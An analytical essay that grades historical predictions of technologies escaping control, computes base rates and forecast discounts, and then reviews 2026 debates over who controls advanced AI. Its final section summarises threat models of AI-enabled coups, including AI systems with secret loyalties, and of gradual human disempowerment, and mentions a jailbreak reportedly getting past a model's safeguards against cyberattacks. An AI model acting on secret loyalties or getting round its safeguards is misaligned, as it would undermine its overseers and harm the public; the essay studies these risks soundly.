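Most people buy bitcoins on an exchange and leave them there, so the exchange holds the secret keys needed to spend them. Trading was concentrated from the start. *From Bitcoin trading to financial super apps* (2026) reports that Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, once handled about 80% of worldwide volume. It collapsed in 2014 with 850,000 bitcoins missing. By 2016 Chinese exchanges handled about 90%, but China then forced them out.

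Binance came next, with 77% of Bitcoin trading at its peak and 27% in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Binance’s Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026). Its current share depends on what counts as the market. EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026) gives its third-quarter share of spot trading in all cryptocurrencies on the ten largest exchanges. Among all exchanges run by companies, its share was 26.5% in August, according to Bloomingbit's *Centralized Exchange Volume Rebounds to $4.3 Trillion; RWA Perpetual Futures Hit Record* (2026). EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026) reports that about a fifth of all spot trading in September took place on decentralised exchanges, which are programs that let people trade without handing their coins to a company.

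A theft in October 2026 showed that a company can freeze stolen digital coins if it issued them. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* that about 40% of the loot was in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem, usually for a dollar each. The issuers froze most of these before the thieves could move them. On the first day, White (2026) counted in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* at least $1.57 billion frozen out of $1.77 billion in Tether's coin, and about $800 million out of $823 million in Circle's. No company could freeze bitcoins or ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

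Access scores 1, because anyone with a smartphone can hold bitcoins. Control scores 0.5, because people who keep their own keys can pay anyone without permission, as May predicted, but most users rely on a company that can freeze their account and report them to the tax office. May was wrong about traceability too. Bitcoin's ledger is public, and in 2021 the FBI traced a ransom that an American pipeline company had paid and recovered most of the bitcoins.

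### Seven shorter cases

May compared encryption with printing, which he said had reduced the power of medieval guilds. But in England printing strengthened the book trade's guild, the Stationers' Company. In 1557 the Crown gave the company a near-monopoly on printing in return for help in suppressing forbidden books. By about 1570 the Protestant writer John Foxe had predicted that either the pope would abolish printing or printing would destroy the pope's power. Fifty years later Rome had lost control of what people read in much of northern Europe, though Protestant rulers also controlled printing by licensing printers.

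The American telephone business opened to competition after Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Independent companies and farmers' cooperatives built their own lines, and in 1906 Paul Latzke's *A Fight with an Octopus* prematurely celebrated their victory over the Bell company. By 1956 nearly three-quarters of American households had a telephone, but Bell companies ran more than four-fifths of the lines. They had also forbidden customers to attach a cup-shaped muffler to the mouthpiece, until a court overruled them that year.

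In 1974, when most computers belonged to institutions, Ted Nelson demanded "computer power to the people" in his book *Computer Lib* and expected people to get it. Fifty years later, a personal computer was an ordinary purchase, and its owner could install or write almost any program without permission.

Rupert Murdoch predicted in 1993 that satellite television would threaten totalitarian governments everywhere. China banned most private dishes a month later, and in 1994 Murdoch's Asian service dropped BBC news from its broadcasts to China. In Iran, by contrast, millions watched foreign channels on illegal dishes. Wael Ghonim, who ran a Facebook page that helped start Egypt's 2011 uprising, said that giving a society the internet was enough to liberate it, but in 2015 he said he had been wrong. Most Egyptians are now online, but a 2018 law lets regulators treat any account with more than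 5,000 followers as a media outlet and block it.

Two predictions concerned physical goods. In *Makers* (2012), Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, expected desktop 3D printers to let anyone become a manufacturer. A good printer now costs less than $300, but it mostly makes small plastic objects, and people still buy nearly everything from companies. In *The Third Industrial Revolution* (2011), the economist Jeremy Rifkin predicted that hundreds of millions of people would generate their own power and share it. More than a third of Australian homes have solar panels and can use the power they generate at no extra cost. But network companies decide what households can sell, and since 2020 South Australia has been able to switch off new rooftop systems remotely.

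### The ten verdicts

| Technology (scoring date) | Prediction | Access | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press (1620) | Foxe: printing will end the pope's power | 0.5: books were cheaper, but most people could not read | 0.5: Rome lost much of northern Europe, but rulers licensed printers |
| Telephone (1956) | Latzke: independents have beaten Bell | 1: most American homes had one | 0: Bell ran most lines and set the terms |
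| Radio (1972) | Radio Broadcast: citizens will be closer to government | 0.5: most people could only listen | 0: governments decided who could broadcast |
| Personal computer (2024) | Nelson: computing power will pass to the people | 1: an ordinary purchase | 1: owners can run almost any program |
| Open-source software (2026) | Stallman: users will not depend on one company | 1: free to everyone | 0.5: true mainly for those who run it themselves |
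| Bitcoin (2026) | May: states will lose control of economic dealings | 1: needs only a smartphone | 0.5: true for people who keep their own keys |
| Satellite television (2026) | Murdoch: it threatens totalitarian governments | 0.5: common in many closed societies, but not China | 0.5: Iran's ban failed, China's mostly worked |
| Social media (2026) | Ghonim: the internet will liberate societies | 1: most Egyptians are online | 0: the state can block accounts and arrest users |
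| Desktop 3D printing (2026) | Anderson: anyone can be a manufacturer | 1: printers are cheap | 0: companies still make nearly everything |
| Rooftop solar (2026) | Rifkin: people will generate and share their own power | 0.5: hard for tenants and people in flats | 0.5: households control what they use, but not what they sell |

The explanation drawn from the internet's history fits six of these verdicts about control well. Telephones and social media need a company to keep them running, while personal computers don't. Open-source software, Bitcoin and solar panels can work without one, but most people choose the easier version that a company manages. Satellite television fits partly, because China could exert control through Murdoch's company but Iran had no such hold over foreign broadcasters.

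The idea that a technology escapes control when people can use it without relying on a company fits 3D printing, radio and the printing press badly. People with a 3D printer need a supplier only for plastic, but they can't print most of what they want. Radio fits even worse, because amateurs built transmitters without any company's help and governments still controlled them by locating the transmitters in use. Printing presses were also hard to hide. Encryption may therefore have escaped control partly because people can use it in private, which the internet cases alone did not show.

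### Wu's cycle

Tim Wu, whose 2006 forecast of growing government power came true, proposed a different explanation in *The Master Switch* (2010). He argued that information industries go through "the Cycle". A new technology is at first open to amateurs and small firms. Customers tire of its poor quality, and established companies feel threatened. A powerful businessman, often with government help, then brings the industry under one company or cartel, which improves the service but decides who can use it and how. Eventually a new invention or government action opens the industry again.

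Radio between 1922 and 1934 fits this pattern very well, and so does its reopening. In the 1940s regulators made NBC give up one of its two networks, which became ABC (Common Dreams, 2015). The telephone fits less well than it first appears. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a 2011 review of Wu's book by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, points out that many independent telephone companies were not idealists and hoped to become the new monopolists. The independents had more telephones than Bell in 1907 (3.1 million against 3.0 million) and still had 45% of the market in 1913. Decherney and colleagues found that Bell's purchases of independent companies fell sharply after its settlement with the government that year, which Wu thought had approved a monopoly.

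Wu built his theory partly from those two industries, so the others are a better test. Printing in England opened up when Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, and open-source software opened up an industry that companies had closed. Wu could count both as the reopening stage, but if opening and closing both confirm the Cycle, almost nothing could refute it. A testable version would say that an open technology comes under the control of one company or cartel within fifty years. The personal computer is a counterexample, because anyone can still write programs for it even though Microsoft has dominated its operating systems for decades. Wu's supporters can reply that the closing happened on other devices. A review of his book in The American Prospect (2011) described Zittrain's fear that viruses would drive people from personal computers to safer devices tied to one company, and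 many people now do most of their computing on phones.

Bitcoin has partly followed Wu's Cycle. Mining is more concentrated than in 2017, but three groups of exchanges have dominated trading in turn and none has kept its position. Wu's argument is still a reason for caution about the newer cases. NBC appeared only four years after the prediction in Radio Broadcast, but Bell took decades to recover its position. A half mark for control may therefore not be settled after ten years.

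### Success rates for access and control

Six of the ten predictions about access held in full and the other four held partly, for a score of 8 out of 10. The predictions about control scored 3.5 out of 10, with one holding in full, five holding partly and four failing. The people who made these predictions were usually right that the technologies would reach the public, but usually wrong or only half right about who would be in charge.

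The two most doubtful control verdicts are those on the personal computer and the printing press. The personal computer's score falls from 1 to 0.5 if phones count as the personal computers of 2024. The printing press could score 1 if judged only by its effect on the pope's power, or 0 if judged by whether individuals could print what they liked. Without these two cases, the control rate falls from 35% to 25% (2 points out of 8), and no prediction about control holds in full. The access rate barely changes, at 81%.

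Leaving out encryption also affects the control rate. If encryption were counted as a separate technology, with the full mark it received as claim 3, the rate for all eleven technologies would be 41%.

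## From verdicts to a base rate and a discount

Of the twelve predictions that the internet would escape control, one had held by 2026, four had partly held and seven had failed. With half a mark for each partial success, they score 3 out of 12, or 25%. In 2006 the same predictions scored 4.5 out of 12, or 38%. The score fell as China's filter matured, governments began collecting tax on cross-border sales, and most listeners returned to licensed music.

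A rate from twelve cases could easily be some way off. Statisticians often handle small samples with the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which here amounts to adding half a success and half a failure:

estimate = (3 + 0.5) / (12 + 1) ≈ 0.27

With no cases, the formula gives 50%, and each case pulls the estimate towards the observed rate. The underlying rate is the share that would hold if someone could grade a very large number of similar claims. If the method's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that this rate lies between 8% and 53%.

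The range is calculated as if every outcome were a clear success or a clear failure, so it is only approximate when some claims get half marks. Half marks vary less than full successes and failures, which probably makes the range a little too wide. But the range doesn't account for doubts about the verdicts. A strict scorer could defend taking half a mark away from each of four claims, leaving 1 out of 12, or 8%. A lenient scorer could argue for giving half a mark to each of the seven failures, raising the total to 6.5, or 54%. Few people would settle every doubt in the same direction, but disagreement about verdicts could move the rate about as far as the small sample could.

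### Why twelve claims are not twelve tests

The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but they aren't. For example, three of them relied on users' locations staying hidden, so they were likely to fail together.

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect:

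design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a group resemble each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry as much information.

Suppose the three themes (control, borders and intermediaries) are separate groups of four claims, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the twelve claims are worth about 6.3 independent ones. Now suppose all twelve form a single group, because they concern the same network, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, and the claims are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Both values of ρ are assumptions, because twelve verdicts are too few to measure it.

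To find the ranges, the table shrinks the successes and failures in proportion and then adds the two halves as before.

| Assumption | Independent claims | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve are independent | 12 | 27% | 8–53% |
| Three groups of four, ρ = 0.3 | 6.3 | 28% | 5–63% |
| One group of twelve, ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 34% | 1–85% |

The estimate rises down the table only because the added halves count for more when there is less evidence. In the bottom row the verdicts rule out almost nothing. The middle row is probably closest to the truth, because the themes failed for partly different reasons. Shoppers kept using middlemen because they needed help with searching and delivery, which had little to do with whether a government could find them.

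### One technology or many

Grading more internet predictions would do little to improve a forecast about a new technology. With a thousand graded, we would know the internet's rate very precisely, but we would still have the history of only one technology, and the forecast needs a rate based on several technologies.

The ten other technologies scored 3.5 out of 10 on control. Encryption adds 1, and the internet adds about 0.2, the average score of the eleven claims that aren't about encryption. The total is roughly 4.7 out of 12, and the Jeffreys formula gives (4.7 + 0.5) / (12 + 1) = 0.40, with a 95% range of 16% to 67%.

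These cases overlap less than the internet claims do, but they aren't fully independent. Social media run on the internet, for example, and Bitcoin depends on encryption. Even a ρ of 0.1 across all twelve would make them equivalent to 5.7 independent cases. The estimate also depends on which technologies are on the list, and it falls to about a third without the personal computer and the printing press.

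The two rates have different uses. The 27% rate suits new claims about the internet itself, such as a prediction that a new protocol will end blocking, and is fair for comparing people who wrote about the same network. The six forecasts of growing control scored 5 out of 6 by 2026, which gives an estimate of 79%, with a range of 44% to 98%. But Lessig made half of them, and the five that could be judged in 2006 scored only 2.5 out of 5 then.

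For a new technology, the 79% would be as misleading as the 27%, because it also comes from a single case. If forecasts of decentralisation get 40%, forecasts of central control should get 60% to be consistent. A half mark then counts equally for both sides, which suits mixed outcomes such as bitcoin, where owners who keep their own keys escape control but most users don't.

### Putting a number on the writers' confidence

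To measure the internet writers' calibration, we have to infer probabilities they never stated, which is sometimes possible. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, an Open Philanthropy analysis, Muehlhauser (2016) noticed that Kahn and Wiener had added a list of 25 "less likely" innovations to their 100 forecasts. They described these 25 as even bets, give or take a factor of five, so the probabilities ran from about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have considered each of the original 100 more than 83% likely. When a panel of experts graded those 100 for Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, they judged fewer than half good and timely.

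The internet writers left fewer clues about how confident they were. An estimate of 90% may even be too low for Barlow, but it is probably too high for Johnson and Post, who wrote "likely". It makes sense to start with 90% and see whether lower figures change the answer.

If a forecaster gives every claim the same probability p, and a share r of the claims come true, the Brier score simplifies to

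Brier score = r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first part is the penalty that anyone who can't tell the good claims from the bad ones has to accept. The second part is the extra penalty for missing the base rate. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25 the score is 0.19 + 0.42 = 0.61. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. (Half marks count here as half a success and half a failure.)

| Assumed confidence | Decentralising claims, 2006 | Decentralising claims, 2026 | Central-control claims, 2006 | Central-control claims, 2026 |
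|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The people who predicted decentralisation scored worse than a coin flip at every confidence level above 50%, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of 90%. Even if all seven failures earned half a mark, a forecaster who was 90% sure would score 0.38, which is still worse than a coin flip.

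The last two columns show that a reader who checked in 2006 would have found both camps overconfident. The pessimists' good score came from the following twenty years, and only Wu among them had said how long to wait. Their score is therefore not enough to conclude that they simply knew better.

### The general record of technology forecasts

Studies of other long-range forecasts have found anywhere from 7% to 89% of them correct. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the studies scored the forecasts.

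Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. The graders could give partial credit, much like the half marks used here for structural claims. The average grade was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts earned at least half a mark. That share rose to 89% when Kott and Perconti counted every forecast that pointed to a line of research still making progress.

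That test was fairly easy to pass. A weapon counted if any developed country had tested a finished version, sold it or used it experimentally, even if hardly any army owned one. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts too vague to grade. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, and they called this a serious limitation.

Predicting a date is much harder. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was correct only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones. Many of the failed forecasts were wrong only about the date. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting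 whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when.

Mullins, who co-wrote that study, then ran a larger test with the same margin. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Of those about technology, 37% were correct. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten, which contradicts the earlier finding. The longer forecasts may have done as well partly because the margin grows with the length of the forecast, from a six-year window at ten years to an eighteen-year window at thirty. Mullins calculated that random guesses would have been right 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, did not find that comparison convincing, although he had commissioned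 the study.

#### Three novelists and a harsher marker

The evidence closest to structural claims comes from science-fiction writers. Arb Research, a small research firm, searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions and graded them. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. He considered this respectable for casual guesses about events at least thirty years away, many of which were far from obvious. The result also supported his argument, since he was defending long-range forecasts about AI against people who thought them hopeless.

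Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his percentages. Together the three writers had 171 predictions right, 218 wrong and 69 in between. Leaving out the 69 gives an accuracy of 44%, and counting them as wrong gives 37%.

Arb Research also divided the same predictions in a way that matters more here, separating those about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The three writers were right on 110 of 216 predictions of the first kind (51%) but only 61 of 173 of the second (35%). Wise found the same pattern in American predictions from before 1940. Claims about who will control a technology are of the second kind. The 35% is close to the 40% from the twelve technologies, even though the authors and subjects were mostly different.

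Luu graded much more severely, marking predictions exactly as written and counting a near miss as a miss. Among the well-known futurists whose predictions were specific enough to score, the best got 10% right. Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right (7%) on a list that an admirer had cited to support the 86% figure. On the same basis, Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up and pointed out that Arb Research had marked as correct a passage about computers in sport that consisted mostly of questions.

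Luu is right that vague predictions can make a record look better than it is. But the futurists in that review became famous for bold predictions, which fail more often. At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | It existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
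| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Karnofsky | 389 by three novelists | Clearly right, leaving out near misses | 44% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, ten or more years ahead | It happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than ten years ahead | It happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Luu | 59 by Kurzweil | True exactly as written | 7% |

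The success rate of the twelve internet claims depends heavily on the marking rule. Only one claim held in full, a rate of 8%. Leaving out the four partial successes, as Karnofsky did, gives 1 out of 8, or 13%. Giving each partial success half a mark raises the rate to 25%, and counting each as a full success raises it to 42%.

The base rate also depends on the subject of the forecasts. The ten predictions about access scored 80%, close to Kott and Perconti's 76%, but both figures mostly measure whether a technology arrived. The good record of technology forecasts in general is therefore not a reason to trust a forecast about control.

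### The discount

The obvious way to discount a forecast is to take a plain average of the stated probability and the base rate, but this treats a step from 50% to 59% as equal to one from 90% to 99%. The second step is much bigger in practice, since it cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred. Log-odds reflect this. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the rule is

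adjusted log-odds = (1 − w) × stated log-odds + w × base-rate log-odds

The weight w is how much the past record should count. When w is 0, the adjusted forecast equals the forecaster's figure, and when w is 1, it equals the base rate.

If someone is 80% sure that a new technology will decentralise control, their odds are 4 to 1 and their log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39. For a base rate of 40%, the log-odds are ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. With w = 0.3, the adjusted log-odds are 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.85. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the log-odds, converts this to a probability of 70%. With w = 0.5, the probability is 62%. For a claim about the internet itself, with a base rate of 27%, the probabilities would be 66% and 55% respectively.

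Forecasts of central control go through the same rule with a base rate of 60%.

| Stated probability | Decentralisation, w = 0.3 | Decentralisation, w = 0.5 | Central control, w = 0.3 | Central control, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 80% | 71% | 84% | 79% |
| 95% | 87% | 78% | 90% | 84% |

The rule lowers confident forecasts on both sides, but it lowers those of decentralisation more. It can also raise a probability, so someone who gives decentralisation a 20% chance should move up to 29% at w = 0.5. This is the same correction as cutting an 80% forecast of central control to 71%, and the two probabilities still add up to 100%.

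The rule discounts extreme claims only lightly. At w = 0.5 it reduces 99% to 89%, while a plain average would reduce it to 70%. The 89% is reasonable if the forecaster has very strong evidence, but far too high if the 99% is bravado. Asking forecasters what odds they would accept in a bet before applying the rule should remove some of the bravado.

#### Choosing the weight

With a few hundred old forecasts about control, each with a stated probability, anyone could calculate which w would have given the best Brier score. No such collection exists, so the nearest evidence comes from quizzes. Muehlhauser cites a review which found that untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right about 70–80% of the time. If guessing would be right half the time, a weight of 0.37 turns 90% into 80%, 0.5 turns it into 75%, and 0.61 turns it into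 70%.

Forecasts about control probably need at least as much correction as quiz answers. Quiz players soon learn whether they were right, but a forecaster may wait decades, and Muehlhauser thought long-range forecasts were likely to be harder to calibrate. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability because of the record needs a smaller correction, since the full correction would count the same evidence twice.

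How closely the new case resembles the old ones also matters. Limiting the base rate to the most similar technologies quickly leaves too few cases. For example, the telephone and social media both need a company to keep them running, and both scored 0 on control, but two cases can't support a rate of 0%. It is safer to keep all twelve technologies in the base rate and lower w when a forecaster can explain what makes the new case different.

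That explanation should identify something that decided earlier verdicts, such as whether people can easily get the technology and use it without a supplier, and show that the new case differs in that respect. Calling the technology unprecedented is not enough, because Johnson and Post said much the same about the internet. A weight of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point, and 0.3 suits a forecaster who can give such an explanation. Forecasters should choose the weight before they calculate the answer, and anyone who gives optimists 0.5 and pessimists 0.3 needs to justify the difference.

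The adjusted forecast varies less than the base rate. At w = 0.3, raising the base rate from 16% to 67% moves the adjusted value of an 80% forecast from 62% to 76%. At w = 0.5, the same change moves it from 47% to 74%, so a larger weight also makes the result depend more on a poorly known base rate.

Even a weight of 0.5 would have discounted the early internet writers' forecasts too little. It would have lowered their assumed 90% to 71% and their Brier score from 0.61 to 0.40, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

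## Who is said to control advanced AI, and what the evidence of 2026 shows

Forecasts about who will control AI vary about as widely as forecasts about the internet did. Some people expect nobody to control it. Others expect control to go to a small group, to states, to the ordinary mix of institutions that governs other technologies, or to AI systems themselves. These forecasts depend partly on who holds the chips, data centres and other resources that advanced AI needs. The events of 2026 tested some of the forecasts.

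### Five claims

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Many people think publication puts a model beyond anyone's control. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights are "shared globally in minutes". He argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. The article compares his argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and it calls for a ban on models that fail safety reviews. Peng may be right about determined users, but a rule that binds legitimate companies still affects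 which models most people use.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects open weights to lead to state control instead. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), he argues that open weights discourage investment in better models, and that if open models came to dominate, the state would end up providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". The article argues that he misunderstands how markets create value, and it favors a mix of open and proprietary models.

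Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power. People who stage a coup have usually needed help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their argument, gives three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. The three authors include heads of state and military officials among the likely plotters, although their work is often cited for the claim that a few companies will control AI. They do not forecast that a coup will happen.

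Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to be the main actors. If one state were about to build AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying to dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The argument holds only if rivals can notice a project in time and damage it before its owner copies the weights elsewhere. It is also more about how states would restrain each other than about how a state would control its own companies.

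Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt the products, and they argue that the later stages will take decades, as with earlier technologies. Institutions would therefore have time to adapt, and people and organisations would keep control. In a later essay for the institute, they argue that trying to keep AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas investing in resilience spreads defences across society. A critic can accept that economic change will be slow and still worry about misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganise.

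*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could collectively lose control without a coup or rebellion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people. Competition would push them to automate anyway, because organisations that kept people in charge would be slower than their rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is partly convincing, because a society whose institutions were failing might be unable to keep building chips and power stations.

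More than one of these claims can be true at the same time. For example, a state could command a few companies while criminals ran downloaded models, and people could gradually become less important over the same period.

### Chips, data centres and power

The internet's history suggests that governments gain control where many people depend on a few suppliers within the state's reach. AI has five main control points.

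| Control point | Who holds it | What a state can do | Nearest internet counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers, with TSMC as the main manufacturer | Require a licence for each export | Network equipment, though more companies could supply it |
| Data centres and power | Large cloud and AI companies | Refuse permits or electricity, or seize the site | Hosting companies |
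| Trained weights | The developer, or anyone after publication | Forbid publication, but not recall copies | Encryption programs and copied songs |
| Hosted access | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier | Order the company to suspend it | CompuServe and Facebook |
| Distribution to users | Chatbot companies, app stores and phone makers | Have apps removed and websites blocked | App stores and default search engines |

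Chips are probably the most concentrated of the five. By most estimates, Nvidia's products supply more than half of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips designed outside China, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The internet never depended on so few companies, because a country could go online with ordinary equipment from several suppliers.

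The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed the restrictions in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip if the government received a quarter of the revenue. But export controls work best on future sales, because a chip already delivered keeps working without Nvidia's permission. Smugglers have also moved some chips into China, and the restrictions have given Chinese companies such as Huawei a strong reason to develop their own chips.

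A large data centre is much harder to hide than a chip. Companies planned sites for 2026 that would each draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. A government can withhold a building permit or a grid connection without passing any law about AI. Kurbalija wrote in CircleID that every AI query is a physical event under some country's jurisdiction.

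In most cases that country is the United States. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that it had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI systems they could identify, and China 15%. Their data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and secretive Chinese projects are probably harder to find, so the true American share may be lower. The three largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) own many of the largest AI data centres. AI companies without enough data centres of their own, such as Anthropic, rent from them.

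### Hosted access

A hosted model runs on the company's computers and users receive only its answers, so the company can monitor each request, refuse it or close the account. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead, so an order to those three companies would cover most use of the strongest models.

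The US government gave such an order on 12 June 2026, in a letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on its own staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

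CompuServe had faced a similar problem in Germany in 1995. Websites later learned to detect visitors' locations, but this would not have helped Anthropic. A network address may show that someone is in Chicago, but not whether they are American.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks, and Anthropic disagreed with it about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, which found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

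The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers, so a rule about them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary customers. Export controls had not traditionally covered the remote use of software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review disputed the view that giving access to a model counts as releasing it. One argument for that view is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the law doesn't treat software as released merely because someone might laboriously extract its secrets. The models went offline despite these doubts, because Anthropic complied first and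 objected in public.

#### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Its main provision, which Lawfare describes as notably hands-off, allowed a developer to ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and to choose whether the government could examine it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also found that the order did not go as far as formal licensing. Just Security argued that a compulsory system would need legislation, and that the courts would quickly block one imposed without it.

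OpenAI's next release made the programme look less voluntary. On 26 June the company gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for the limited release. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto preapproval system. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also concluded that the arrangement was a de facto preapproval system. His October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), added that the framework remained unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

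Conner's description fits the events of June and July better than the text of the executive order does. But two episodes in one summer don't prove that the system will last, and a company might grant a request for reasons other than fear. The episodes support the prediction of state control, although they involved one government commanding its own companies rather than rivals sabotaging each other. They are also relevant to the warning about small groups, because the GPT-5.6 preview gave a few selected organisations exclusive access for about two weeks. Conner raised the hypothetical that under secret rules a president could grant such access to his own party and deny it to the other, but there is no sign that this has happened.

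#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon since February. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

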